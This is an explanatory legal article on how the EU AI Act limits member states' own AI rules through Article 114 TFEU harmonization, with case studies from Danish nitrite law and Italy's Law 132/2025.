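# How the EU AI Act Limits National AI Rules, and What the US Preemption Debate Makes of It

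## How a single-market regulation overrides national law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets common rules for artificial intelligence in the Union's 27 member states and stops those states from adding many rules of their own. When higher-level law displaces lower-level law in this way, lawyers call it preemption. Politicians in the United States have argued over whether a federal law should displace state AI laws, and both sides have pointed to the European case. The European mechanism comes from trade law and is much older than AI.

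### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI by risk and imposes more duties on riskier systems. It bans the practices in the top tier, including manipulating people in harmful ways, scoring them by their social behavior and reading their emotions at work or in school, though some bans have exceptions. High-risk systems come next and carry most of the duties. Some are parts of products already covered by safety law, like toys, cars and medical devices. Others stand alone, like software that screens job applicants, detects cheating in exams or rates people's creditworthiness. The "provider", who develops such a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it and make human oversight possible. The "deployer", who uses it professionally, also has some duties. A lighter tier requires only transparency. People must be able to know that they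 are dealing with a chatbot, and synthetic images, sound and text must carry a mark. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks and have their own chapter, which lawmakers added after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. All other AI carries almost no duties.

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had an AI strategy but no plan for a new regulation. Then an expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society groups demanded binding duties, and some companies asked for legal certainty. The Commission published a draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the final text in spring 2024 and signed it that June. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, with most provisions due to apply two years later.

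The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025) writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that two worries drove the AI Act. One was harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially privacy and non-discrimination, that existing law did not cover well enough. The other was that member states would write their own AI rules to calm their voters, and so split the European market. Lawmakers acknowledged this second worry in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They noted that some member states had already "explored" national rules, and wrote that the Act keeps national governments from restricting how anyone develops, sells or uses AI unless the Act expressly allows it.

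### From the treaty to a national court

The AI Act is a regulation, which under EU law means that it is law in every member state, in the same words, from the day it applies. Companies, citizens and judges can use it without any national statute. A directive, by contrast, is an instruction to the member states, and each parliament has to turn it into national law.

The Union has only the powers that the member states gave it in the treaties, so every EU law needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that gives the Union the power to make it. No treaty article mentions AI. For most of the Act, lawmakers relied on Article 114 of one of these treaties, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). That article lets the Union align national laws to build and run the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. The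 Council decides such laws by qualified majority, so they can bind a member state whose government voted against them.

Article 114 has limits, though they are loose. Germany challenged a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, and in 2000 the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, struck it down. The court held that Article 114 gives the Union no general power to regulate the market, and that a law based on it must genuinely aim to improve how the market works. A ban on tobacco advertisements on parasols and ashtrays had too little to do with trade between states. But Marušić (2025) points out in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that the same case law lets the Union act against trade barriers that do not exist yet, as long as they are likely to arise and the law is designed to prevent them. The Union does not have to name the states whose rules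 it has in mind.

The recital about national rules therefore has a legal function, because Article 114 could hardly have supported the Act without a plausible threat that national laws would diverge. Some scholars still doubt that it can support the whole Act, which reaches far into privacy, discrimination and free expression, and these are not obviously market matters. Marušić sees a case on both sides. The Act does remove fragmentation, which is the purpose of Article 114, but a critic could argue, with support from the tobacco judgment, that the Act's real purpose is to protect rights and that the market is incidental.

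A small part of the Act has a second legal basis, Article 16 TFEU, which concerns the protection of personal data. This article supports the rules on three police uses of AI: identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, assessing the risk that an individual poses, and sorting people into categories by biometric data. The rest of the Act, including nearly everything that matters to companies, is based on Article 114.

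The Union and the member states share the power to legislate on the internal market, but member states may do so only as far as the Union has not. Once the Union acts, it occupies a field, meaning the range of matters its law covers, and member states can no longer legislate freely within it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), an early legal analysis of the Commission's draft, describes two duties that member states have where the Union has fully harmonized a matter. They must disapply their conflicting rules and accept compliant products on their markets.

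Suppose a member state required a national license for credit-scoring software, which the Act lists as high-risk. A provider from another member state complies fully with the Act, sells its software to a local bank without the license, and is fined. The Act has direct effect, so the provider can rely on it in an ordinary national court. If the judge finds that the license rule conflicts with the Act, the judge must disapply the rule, which means giving it no effect in the case. Parliament does not have to repeal it first. The rule may stay on the statute book for years, but the state cannot enforce it against a provider in the same position.

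### Maximum, minimum and partial harmonization

Whether EU law overrides a national rule depends on whether the two conflict, and that depends on the kind of harmonization the EU has chosen. Denmark, for example, has disagreed with the EU over cured meat for more than twenty years. Producers add nitrites to sausage and ham to hold back the bacteria that cause botulism, but nitrites can also form nitrosamines, some of which are carcinogenic. EU food law therefore caps the amount. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1225 of 30 April 2024* (2024) sets out a general cap of 150 milligrams per kilogram of meat until October 2025, when it fell to the equivalent of 120. Denmark's cap is 60 for many products.

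Under maximum harmonization, if the limit is 150 milligrams, no member state may let producers use 200 or restrict them to 60, so a Spanish sausage with 140 milligrams must be allowed on sale in Copenhagen. The nitrite rules work this way, which is why Denmark needs special permission for its own. Because maximum harmonization keeps states from adding further protection, Article 114 requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when a proposal concerns health, safety, the environment or consumers.

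Under minimum harmonization, the same limit of 150 would set only a minimum level of protection. A state still could not allow 200, but Denmark could keep its limit of 60 and refuse the Spanish sausage. EU labor law often works this way. For example, the Union caps the working week at 48 hours, and a member state may set a lower cap, such as 40.

Partial harmonization settles some aspects of a subject and leaves the others to national law. If the Union fixed how much nitrite a sausage may contain but did not regulate warnings on the packet, Denmark would still have to accept the 140-milligram limit. It could, however, require a label about cancer risk, provided the label did not breach the treaty's general rules on free trade between member states.

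Article 114 limits which of these the Union can choose. A law meant to remove differences between national rules defeats its purpose if it invites every state to go further on the same matter. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude from the Court's case law that Article 114 does not permit general minimum harmonization, though they also quote the scholar Stephen Weatherill, who calls the case law on minimum harmonization "a mess". In *Philip Morris*, tobacco companies argued that a directive on tobacco products was unlawful minimum harmonization because it left states room for stricter packaging rules, such as plain packs without logos. The Court upheld the directive by reading it as partial harmonization. It could do so because the directive covered only "certain aspects" of labelling and packaging, referred repeatedly to aspects it did not regulate, and expressly let states go further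 on some points. Lawyers dispute how much of the AI Act can be read in the same way.

### The treaty's exit for stricter national rules

When EU law sets a ceiling on national rules, a member state still has one way to exceed it. The member states wrote this exception into what is now Article 114 when they gave up their vetoes over internal-market laws, and its terms depend heavily on timing.

Under paragraph 4, a state may keep an old rule to protect the environment or the working environment, or on grounds of "major needs" under Article 36 of the treaty, which include public morality, public policy, public security, and the health and life of humans, animals and plants. Paragraph 5, which covers new rules introduced after the Union has harmonized, is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and the rule must address a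 problem that is specific to that state and arose after the Union adopted its law. The Court treats the two differently because the EU institutions knew of the old national rules when they harmonized and chose not to follow them, whereas a new rule is more likely to disrupt what they have just agreed.

In either case the state must notify the Commission, which under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) has six months to approve or reject the rule. The Commission checks for arbitrary discrimination, disguised restrictions on trade and obstacles to the internal market. If the matter is complex and human health is not in danger, it can take up to six months more. If it lets the deadline pass, the rule counts as approved.

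Denmark's nitrite limits show that paragraph 4 can work. The Commission at first refused to let Denmark keep its stricter limits, but the Court overturned the refusal in 2003. According to the trade publication Just Food, the Court held that a state asking to keep an existing rule may argue that it assesses the health risk differently from the EU legislature, and that it needs no new science to do so. Since then Denmark has had to keep seeking new approvals. A Commission decision mentions one from 2010 that expired in May 2015, and a later one expired in May 2024.

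For the 2024 renewal, Denmark had to prove its case. It submitted a new risk assessment and trade figures going back to 1994, and pointed out that no Dane was known to have caught botulism from meat products since 1980. The European Commission was not fully persuaded that less nitrite always means better health, but it accepted the request. It read the treaty's test generously. Since any stricter national rule is in some sense an obstacle to the internal market, the Commission asked only whether the obstacle was out of proportion to the aim. For certain preserved meats, Denmark allowed more nitrite than the Union's new caps, and the Commission approved that limit only until the caps took effect in October 2025, because the exemption covers only national rules that are stricter than the Union's.

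In 2002 the region of Upper Austria tried the route for new rules, drafting a general ban on genetically modified organisms to protect its organic farms and biodiversity. The EU's food safety agency found no new scientific evidence in the file, and nothing to show that the region's ecosystems were unusual. The Commission rejected the request, and in September 2007 the Court of Justice dismissed the final appeal. According to a summary by UNEP, the United Nations' environment program, the court did so because the ban did not address a problem specific to the region. The Commission also rejected a similar request from Poland about genetically modified organisms, for lack of new evidence. Apart from such crops, member states have made little use of the exemption.

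The exceptions in Article 114 TFEU are a poor fit for AI. Paragraph 4, the easier route, requires an existing national rule, and in 2024 the lawmakers could report only that some states had explored rules. A state that wants to address a problem later must use paragraph 5, which covers only the environment and the working environment. Those grounds don't cover a biased credit score, a faked video of a candidate or a chatbot that draws a child into a harmful attachment. They also leave out public health, as well as privacy and non-discrimination, which are two of the main reasons for having an AI Act. A state can bring a specific public health problem to the Commission under paragraph 8, and the Commission must then examine whether to propose measures, but this gives the state no right to act alone.

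A few concerns would meet the first requirement, that they relate to the environment or the working environment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention national limits on the carbon footprint of AI systems, which concern the environment, and rules to make systems accessible, which do not seem to. Software that sets too fast a pace for warehouse workers might count as a working environment concern. But the state would still have to show that the problem was specific to it, which is difficult with software, since the same system is sold in Lisbon and Helsinki and probably does much the same harm in both. Problems specific to one state are most likely to involve language. If a model gave dangerous advice in Estonian and sound advice in English, the problem would be specific to Estonia. The Estonian government could probably document it well, but would still have no ground for filing unless the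 harm fell on people at work.

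## How much of AI policy the Act closes to member states

A member state needs the treaty's exception only for a rule within the field the AI Act occupies. Lawyers mostly agree that this field includes the duties of companies that provide high-risk systems, and that member states can set neither weaker nor stricter duties for them. They disagree about whether the field also includes AI on which the Act imposes few or no duties, which is most AI.

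### What the text covers

Article 1's list of the Act's contents begins with harmonized rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. It also includes bans, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for "certain AI systems" and rules for placing general-purpose models on the market. The first item is not limited to "certain" systems, so as written it covers every AI system. Article 3 defines that term broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter fits the definition, although the Act imposes almost no obligations on the company that makes it.

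In recital 1 of the AI Act, European Union lawmakers ruled out national restrictions on AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Read literally, this requires a government to find permission in the Act for every rule it makes about AI, even a rule about spam filters. Recitals are not binding, however. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, compare them to a formal kind of legislative history, but warn American readers not to dismiss them, because the Court of Justice interprets EU laws in light of their declared purpose. The court will therefore probably consider recital 1 when it interprets Article 1, although it has held in other cases that a recital can only help interpret a rule and cannot itself be one.

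EU product laws usually put this prohibition in an article. The Cyber Resilience Act, which dates from the same year and sets security rules for connected products, has an article headed "Free movement" that forbids member states, on the matters the regulation covers, to impede the sale of products that comply with it. The AI Act has no such article, although its drafters took much of the rest from product law. A company that wants to fight a national AI rule must therefore rely on Article 1, the recital, and the treaty's principle that states may legislate on the internal market only where the Union has not.

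For high-risk systems that is probably enough, since the Act sets detailed requirements and a national addition would plainly compete with them. The omission matters more for all other systems. The standard article protects products that meet a law's requirements, in the matters the law covers. If the Act included this wording, a member state could have argued that a spam filter has no requirements to meet and so gets no protection. Without it, the articles neither explicitly ban national rules nor explicitly limit such a ban.

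### A wide field with few duties

In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that it seemed to stop member states from regulating a huge class of software while imposing duties on only a small part of it. They judged which areas were closed to national law by what the draft covered rather than by whom it burdened. The draft covered the sale and use of all AI systems, and its definition of AI then included software based on "logic" and "statistical" methods, which took in some feature of most software. EU product safety laws normally set requirements for the products they cover, as a law on toys does for toys. Where the Union has set no requirements, member states can usually regulate within the treaty's general rules on trade.

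They concluded that the draft fully harmonized the marketing of AI systems, whatever the risk. Its effect on use was harder to work out. There was little precedent, since earlier laws of this type had placed no duties on users after a product's installation or first use. Article 114 ruled out reading the draft as a general minimum that states could exceed. The remaining possibility was partial harmonization, in which the draft might have settled some aspects of use, such as transparency, and left others to the states.

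The Court had read the tobacco directive this way in *Philip Morris*, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the draft AI Act lacked the wording that had made that reading possible. The draft covered the use of AI systems without limiting itself to "certain aspects" of it. It preserved other national duties on users only for high-risk systems. Oddly, a state therefore had a clearer right to add duties where the Union already regulated users than where it did not. France, which requires public bodies to be open about the algorithms they use in decisions, might have had to stop applying that rule to systems outside the high-risk list.

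Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the result a "cliff edge". Suppose that one program ranks job applicants and another ranks applicants to rent a flat. Hiring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the first program's provider carries the Act's full duties. Private landlords' choice of tenants is not on the list, so unless the second program rates creditworthiness, its provider has almost no duties, and on this reading no member state may add any. They could see the case for uniform rules on high-risk systems, whose requirements are complex, but found it hard to justify forbidding states to regulate the rest. They feared that the Act might deregulate more than it regulated.

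*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules might spread abroad, also read the draft as maximum harmonization, meaning that national law could not go beyond the European rules. It argued that this would help the EU's influence, because companies are more likely to adopt European rules worldwide if those rules are the same across the European market. Food safety rules, which differ between member states, have not spread in this way.

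The final text eases some of the worries. Article 50(6) preserves other transparency duties that national law imposes on deployers. That should save the French rule, since the public bodies it binds are deployers. A state could also require shops to tell customers that software had set their prices, if other EU law allows it. Article 26 keeps the draft's provision for national duties on deployers of high-risk systems. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of an AI system, which slightly shrinks the area closed to national rules.

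None of this helps a state that wants to regulate providers, and it may even hurt one that wants to regulate deployers. Because the Act expressly preserves some national duties, companies can argue that it excludes those it does not mention. Lawmakers could have clarified this in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 1, but their only change to that article was to extend the clause on support for small businesses to somewhat larger companies.

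*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, gives the most sweeping account of the final Act. It calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" that occupies nearly the whole policy space of AI systems while imposing duties on only a fraction of them. It argues that the Act's deregulatory effect far exceeds its regulatory one, and that this is by design because the Act's true purpose is to prevent fragmentation. Public debate misses this, the article argues, because it concentrates on the detailed requirements. The article doesn't object to harmonization as such, but argues that people should debate the Act as a law that integrates a market as well as one that regulates a technology.

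The claim about purpose fits the Act's legal basis in Article 114 well. The claim about effect depends on the broad reading of the occupied field. If the field is narrower, the Act has displaced much less national law.

### Readings that leave states more room

The main alternative reading is that the Act harmonizes only what it regulates: the banned practices, high-risk systems, certain transparency duties and general-purpose models. Its supporters can point to recital 8, where lawmakers described the Act as rules for the sale and use of "certain AI systems". They can add that the Act has no free-movement article and that a recital can't create a prohibition by itself. On this view, the Union has not legislated on the tenant-ranking program.

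A company would answer with recital 26, where lawmakers explained that they had matched the rules to the risks. This suggests that they looked at low-risk AI and decided that it needed no binding rules. If so, a national duty would upset a balance that the Union had already struck. Much of the dispute is over whether the absence of a rule in the Act is a decision or a gap. The company's argument seems stronger for uses that lawmakers demonstrably considered than for uses that nobody had thought of in 2024.

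Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, accepts that the Act sets a ceiling on the duties of providers, but argues that it leaves states room elsewhere, because one duty of deployers is only a floor. Article 27 requires public authorities and some private companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy certain high-risk systems. Because nobody has to deploy AI, an authority may refuse a system, and so it may also examine one more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, or examine one that is not high-risk. Gill-Pedro imagines a local authority that worries a spam filter it is considering will discard emails from people in a psychiatric crisis. The Act requires no assessment of a spam filter, but the authority may carry one out anyway and then decide against the filter.

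The legal support comes from *Keck*, a 1993 judgment on the free movement of goods. The Court separated rules about a product itself, like its composition or packaging, from rules about how traders sell it, like shop opening hours. Selling rules generally fall outside the treaty's ban on trade barriers if they affect domestic and imported goods equally. Gill-Pedro compares an authority's decision not to deploy AI to a selling rule. The provider loses a sale but never had a right to one, just as Swedish meat producers have no say when a university serves more vegetarian food. The provider also cannot rely on the freedom to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the Charter binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law.

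This argument is convincing for an authority choosing its own tools, but it covers little legislation and is of little use to a parliament that wants to control what private companies do with AI. Gill-Pedro excludes complete bans and decisions that discriminate against foreign systems, and concedes that the conclusion may fail if authorities coordinate their refusals in a way that divides the market.

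The Court of Justice has not settled any of this. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two references from national courts as the first cases there to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, not the powers of member states. A reference usually takes more than a year to decide, so national governments must decide whether to legislate based on their lawyers' best guess.

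### Three invented national laws

Suppose a member state bans the sale of any AI system whose training and operation emit more than a set amount of carbon. This is a condition on marketing, so on the broad reading the Act bars it, and no article authorizes it. The treaty's exception for new rules covers the environment, but only for problems specific to the state making the rule, and the emissions of a system sold across Europe are not specific to any one state.

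On the narrower reading, the state could argue that the Act sets no carbon limit and so leaves member states free to set their own. A cautious government lawyer might expect this argument to fail, because Article 1 names environmental protection among the Act's concerns and lawmakers addressed energy use elsewhere in the text, choosing documentation duties for general-purpose models and voluntary codes over a cap. Even if the state won that point, its limit would be a requirement on the product itself, which is the kind of national rule the treaty's general trade rules restrict most.

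Now suppose that the state requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to write a safety plan and submit it to a national agency. The Act already has rules on this subject. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that providers of these models must take measures against risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since August 2026. The national law would add to them for the same companies, under a different supervisor. It fails on either reading, and the treaty's exception does not cover it, because the exception's grounds do not include public safety in general.

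A member state would have the best chance of regulating models that a developer has trained but not released. Recital 1 mentions AI systems, not models, and Article 1 covers only the placing of models on the market. A national duty that applied only to models used inside the developer's own company might therefore fall outside the field the Act covers. Such a law would be narrow, and this argument for it would no longer hold once the developer put the model on the market.

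The hardest case is a ban on a private use of AI. Suppose a member state forbids landlords to rank prospective tenants with AI, but exempts software that rates creditworthiness, which the Act classes as high-risk. If the Act closes all use of all AI systems to national rules, the ban is unlawful. The exception in Article 50(6) covers only transparency duties, and the treaty's exception for new national rules doesn't cover housing. If the Act harmonizes only what it regulates, the state may impose the ban, but it must still comply with the treaty's rules on free trade.

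Those rules can apply to a ban on use. Italy once banned motorcycles from towing trailers, and the Court treated this as a barrier to trade because few people will buy a trailer they may not use. But it upheld the ban for road safety reasons. A state that banned tenant-ranking software would likewise have to show that the ban protected tenants and that a milder rule, such as a duty to explain the ranking, would not be enough. It might well succeed. Whether the ban survives therefore depends almost entirely on which reading of the Act the Court adopts, whereas the carbon limit and the safety plan would probably fail under either.

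### The gap before the high-risk duties apply

Even where the Act clearly occupies the field, many of its rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that safety law already covers, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the compromise text of the Omnibus, attributes the delays to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their own supervision. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Union only bought itself time.

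A member state that wanted to regulate hiring software before December 2027 could argue that the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to providers until then, so a provider can't yet claim that complying with them gives it access to the whole EU market. A national law that expired on the day those duties began would not conflict with any of them.

The case against interim national duties is stronger, at least for duties on providers. The Union exercised its power when it adopted the Act, and Article 1 has applied since February 2025. While states wait to put a directive into national law, the Court forbids them to adopt measures that would seriously compromise the directive's result, and it would probably apply a rule at least as strict here. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to spare companies a burden they could not yet carry efficiently, and national substitutes would bring that burden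 back, possibly in 27 versions. Interim duties on deployers are more likely to be allowed, because Article 26 leaves some room for national law even after the high-risk duties apply.

If a company challenged such a law and a national court referred the question to the Court of Justice in early 2027, the EU duties for hiring software could be in force before the ruling, which might then come too late to matter. That delay gives a determined government some practical freedom, but a national court can disapply the law without waiting for the ruling, and few companies would build a compliance program around a rule that would last only a year.

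The Union dealt with one new problem itself by adding a ban, through the Omnibus, on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such output. The recitals of the Council of the EU text preserve prosecution under other criminal law and victims' remedies under national law. Member states can therefore still punish people who make such images, but the Union decides what safeguards providers must build into their software.

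## What member states may still regulate, and how Italy's law was cut back

Member states can still do a good deal about AI besides punishing people who make fake sexual images. They can regulate matters outside the AI Act, set stricter rules on a few matters where the Act expressly allows it, and handle much of the Act's enforcement. Italy's government tested these limits in 2024 with a bill for a national AI law, and the European Commission objected to much of it.

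### Matters outside the Act

Under Article 2(3), the Act doesn't apply to AI that people sell or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private contractor does the work. But if police borrow the army's image-recognition software to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use, because the software is no longer used exclusively for those purposes. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 didn't change this exclusion or the clauses in Articles 2, 5 and 26 that allow stricter national law, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

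Italy has used the freedom that Article 2(3) leaves. Article 6 of its AI law, Law 132/2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), exempts the secret services, the armed forces and some police work from most of the law, but still requires them to respect constitutional rights. It leaves the details for the secret services to a special regulation.

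Member states also keep their general laws, such as bans on fraud and the rule that people must pay for damage they cause through negligence. These laws apply when AI is involved, so fraud is still a crime if a chatbot writes the emails, but they set no conditions for selling or using AI. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have harmonized part of negligence law. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, made courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law in each of the 27 member states still governs fault-based claims. For defective products, where liability doesn't require fault, a separate EU directive already limits how strict national rules can be.

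### Where the Act lets states be stricter

Member states have the broadest permission to regulate AI in the workplace. Article 2(11) lets them keep or introduce laws that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI, and encourage collective agreements that do the same. Article 114 of the EU treaty, the legal basis for most of the Act, excludes provisions on the "rights and interests of employed persons" in its second paragraph, so an Act that capped workers' protection would have been open to legal challenge.

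Germany has such a law, the Works Constitution Act, which has specific provisions on AI in the workplace (Bokszczanin-Gołaś, 2026, *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*). One of them lets a works council, the elected body that represents a company's staff, bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

But Article 2(11) covers only employers' use of AI, so a state can't rely on it to make a provider redesign its hiring software. It is also unclear whether job applicants count as workers.

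Two further permissions concern recognizing people at a distance, usually by their faces. The Act bans police from doing this in real time in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious cases. Under Article 5(5), police can use these exceptions only if their state passes a law authorizing it, so the ban remains complete in states that pass no such law. States may also set stricter limits on how police use the exceptions.

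Italy chose to authorize the practice in a decree that took effect on September 30, 2026. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, an article on an Italian legal news site, police need permission from a judicial authority. The Act also allows an independent administrative authority to give permission, so Italy is slightly stricter on this point.

The Act classifies searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk rather than banning it. Article 26(10) requires police to request authorization within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts. It also forbids untargeted searches. States may again set stricter rules. The Italian decree lets police link pictures of faces at certain venues and events to the identity data on people's tickets. They may run facial recognition only after someone has committed a crime, whereas the Act would also allow a search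 connected to a foreseeable threat of a crime. The system deletes the data after seven days.

Article 26(3) covers deployers of high-risk systems in general, and its wording is weaker than that of Article 26(10). Under it, deployers' duties to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system are "without prejudice to other deployer obligations under Union or national law". This clearly preserves existing national duties. It lacks Article 26(10)'s statement that states "may introduce" new ones, but a duty enacted later would also be an obligation under national law.

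Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025, for example, allows AI to support diagnosis and treatment but requires doctors to make the decision, and it gives patients a right to know that AI is involved. Bokszczanin-Gołaś points out that the AI Act contains no principle against replacing medical staff. A hospital that uses a high-risk system is its deployer, and Italy has a good argument for the extra duty under Article 26(3) of the AI Act.

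### Enforcement tasks

The Act also requires states to set up much of its enforcement. Each must name a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and a market surveillance authority, which inspects systems and acts against violations. States also write the rules on penalties, but the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other violations, with lower caps for small companies.

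Each state also decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a city that misuses a high-risk system could pay a large fine in one country and nothing in another. Finally, states run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before they sell it.

This gives governments influence over how likely a provider is to be caught breaking the rules and what happens if it is, but it does not let them change what a provider must build.

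### The Commission's objections to the Italian bill

The Italian government notified the Commission of its bill through the Technical Regulation Information System (TRIS). A 2015 directive requires member states to submit draft technical rules for products and online services before adopting them. The Commission publishes the draft, and the government must normally wait three months before adopting it, during which the Commission and other member states can respond.

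The Commission and other member states can send comments, which the government must take into account as far as possible, or a more serious "detailed opinion", which states that the draft may create obstacles within the internal market. A detailed opinion extends the wait to four months for rules on online services and six months for most rules on products, and the government must report what it intends to do about the objections.

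A government that receives a detailed opinion can still adopt the rule once the waiting period ends, though the Commission may then take the government to court. The Court of Justice held in 1996 and 2000 that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule if the government failed to notify it or adopted it during the waiting period. TRIS can therefore settle a conflict with EU law before any company has to break the national rule and sue.

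The Commission issued its detailed opinion (C(2024) 7814) on the Italian bill on November 5, 2024. According to *AI Legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission asked Italy to refer to the AI Act explicitly and to adopt its definitions, since the bill defined "AI models" differently. If definitions differ, the same software can fall under the rules in one country but not in another.

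The bill would also have required a prominent "AI" mark on generated content, which the Commission considered an unnecessary addition to the Act's own transparency rules. In health care, Italy wanted patients to be told about the technology's benefits and the logic behind its decisions, while the Commission wanted to require only that they be told AI was in use. The Commission also stressed that the national AI authorities had to be independent, and reminded Italy that the Act already had a system of penalties.

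The objection about the professions bears most directly on the dispute over the occupied field. The bill restricted how lawyers, accountants and other professionals could use any AI, and the Commission called for the removal of restrictions on systems that were not high-risk. A lawyer's drafting tool carries few duties under the Act, but the Commission evidently did not think this left Italy free to restrict it. This gives some support to the broad reading of the Act. However, Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission argued from proportionality, and the Commission's opinion doesn't bind the Court of Justice.

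Hogan Lovells thought the easiest solution would be to withdraw the bill, because the Commission had criticized virtually all its key points, but Italy went ahead with it. That same month, senators were considering an amendment that went further and would have required providers of generative AI to track the sources their systems had learned from. The government did not oppose the amendments but said they had to take account of the Commission's opinion.

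### What Parliament changed and what it kept

Italy's Senate passed the bill on March 20, 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies amended it on June 25, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It became Law 132/2025 that September and took effect on October 10.

Parliament addressed many of the objections. Under Article 1, the law must now be interpreted and applied in conformity with the AI Act, and Article 2 takes its definitions of AI systems and models from the Act. Parliament also removed the "AI" mark and limited patients' right to information to the fact that AI is being used. The broadest change is Article 3(5), under which the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. Article 16 authorizes the government to regulate the data and methods used to train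 AI, but repeats this limit for areas the Act covers.

Even without Article 3(5), an Italian judge would have to disapply a rule that conflicts with the Act. Article 3(5) offers a simpler route, because the judge can read a doubtful provision of Law 132 so narrowly that it adds nothing to the Act. Bokszczanin-Gołaś criticizes Italy for making the Act both a minimum and a maximum, which gives up room to regulate that other states keep. Poland's draft law, for example, has no such clause. But this criticism assumes that the Act would otherwise be only a minimum. Few lawyers think that is true of providers' duties, so Italy gave up little there. It may have given up more room to regulate AI that the Act barely covers.

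Several national rules survived, though some are more clearly compatible with the EU Act than others. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, in the cases that existing labor law specifies, and Article 2(11) clearly permits this. Italy's parliament also made spreading deepfakes a crime, which the consultancy noze's guide *AI* (2026) identifies as Article 612-quater of the criminal code. It carries one to five years in prison for harming someone by spreading, without their consent, deceptive images, video or voices made or altered with AI. The offense is specific to AI, but it punishes the person who spreads the fake and places no requirements on the company that made the software.

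The rule on the professions is more open to legal challenge. Article 13 of the Italian law still limits professionals to using AI of every kind for supporting tasks, and requires them to tell clients which systems they use. Article 50(6) of the AI Act preserves national transparency duties, so it probably permits the duty to inform clients. No similar provision permits the limit to supporting tasks when the system isn't high-risk, and the Commission had asked Italy to drop restrictions of this sort.

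The law also requires parental consent before children under 14 can access AI technologies. EU data protection law already lets states set an age from 13 to 16 at which children can consent to online services using their data, but access is a separate matter. If the rule requires a chatbot's provider to check with parents before letting a child use the chatbot, the rule looks like a new obligation, and the provider could cite Article 3(5) against it. A judge might then narrow the rule to consent to data processing.

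Italy kept its choice of authorities, naming the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) as notifying authority and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as market surveillance authority. The ACN operates under the prime minister's office, which in Bokszczanin-Gołaś's view arguably violates the Act's independence requirement. The government is a large user of AI, so the ACN may have to investigate the government it answers to.

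### The decrees of 2026

Law 132 left much of the detail to government decrees. The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two drafts on June 10, 2026. Briotti (2026), in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, reported that government undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano described them as the result of "constant dialogue" with the EU. Both decrees are now in force. Decree 160/2026 covers policing and liability, and Decree 179/2026, which took effect on October 23, covers the authorities, penalties, training and work.

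Italy has enacted civil liability rules close to those in the directive that the Commission withdrew. Victims can ask a court to order access to technical documentation. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the law now presumes a causal link between a violation and the damage. According to noze, the presumption in the June draft applied to violations of the AI Act, so a company that complied with the Act could avoid it. Italy's law leaves the Act's duties unchanged, but breaching them may cost a company more in Italy than in Germany.

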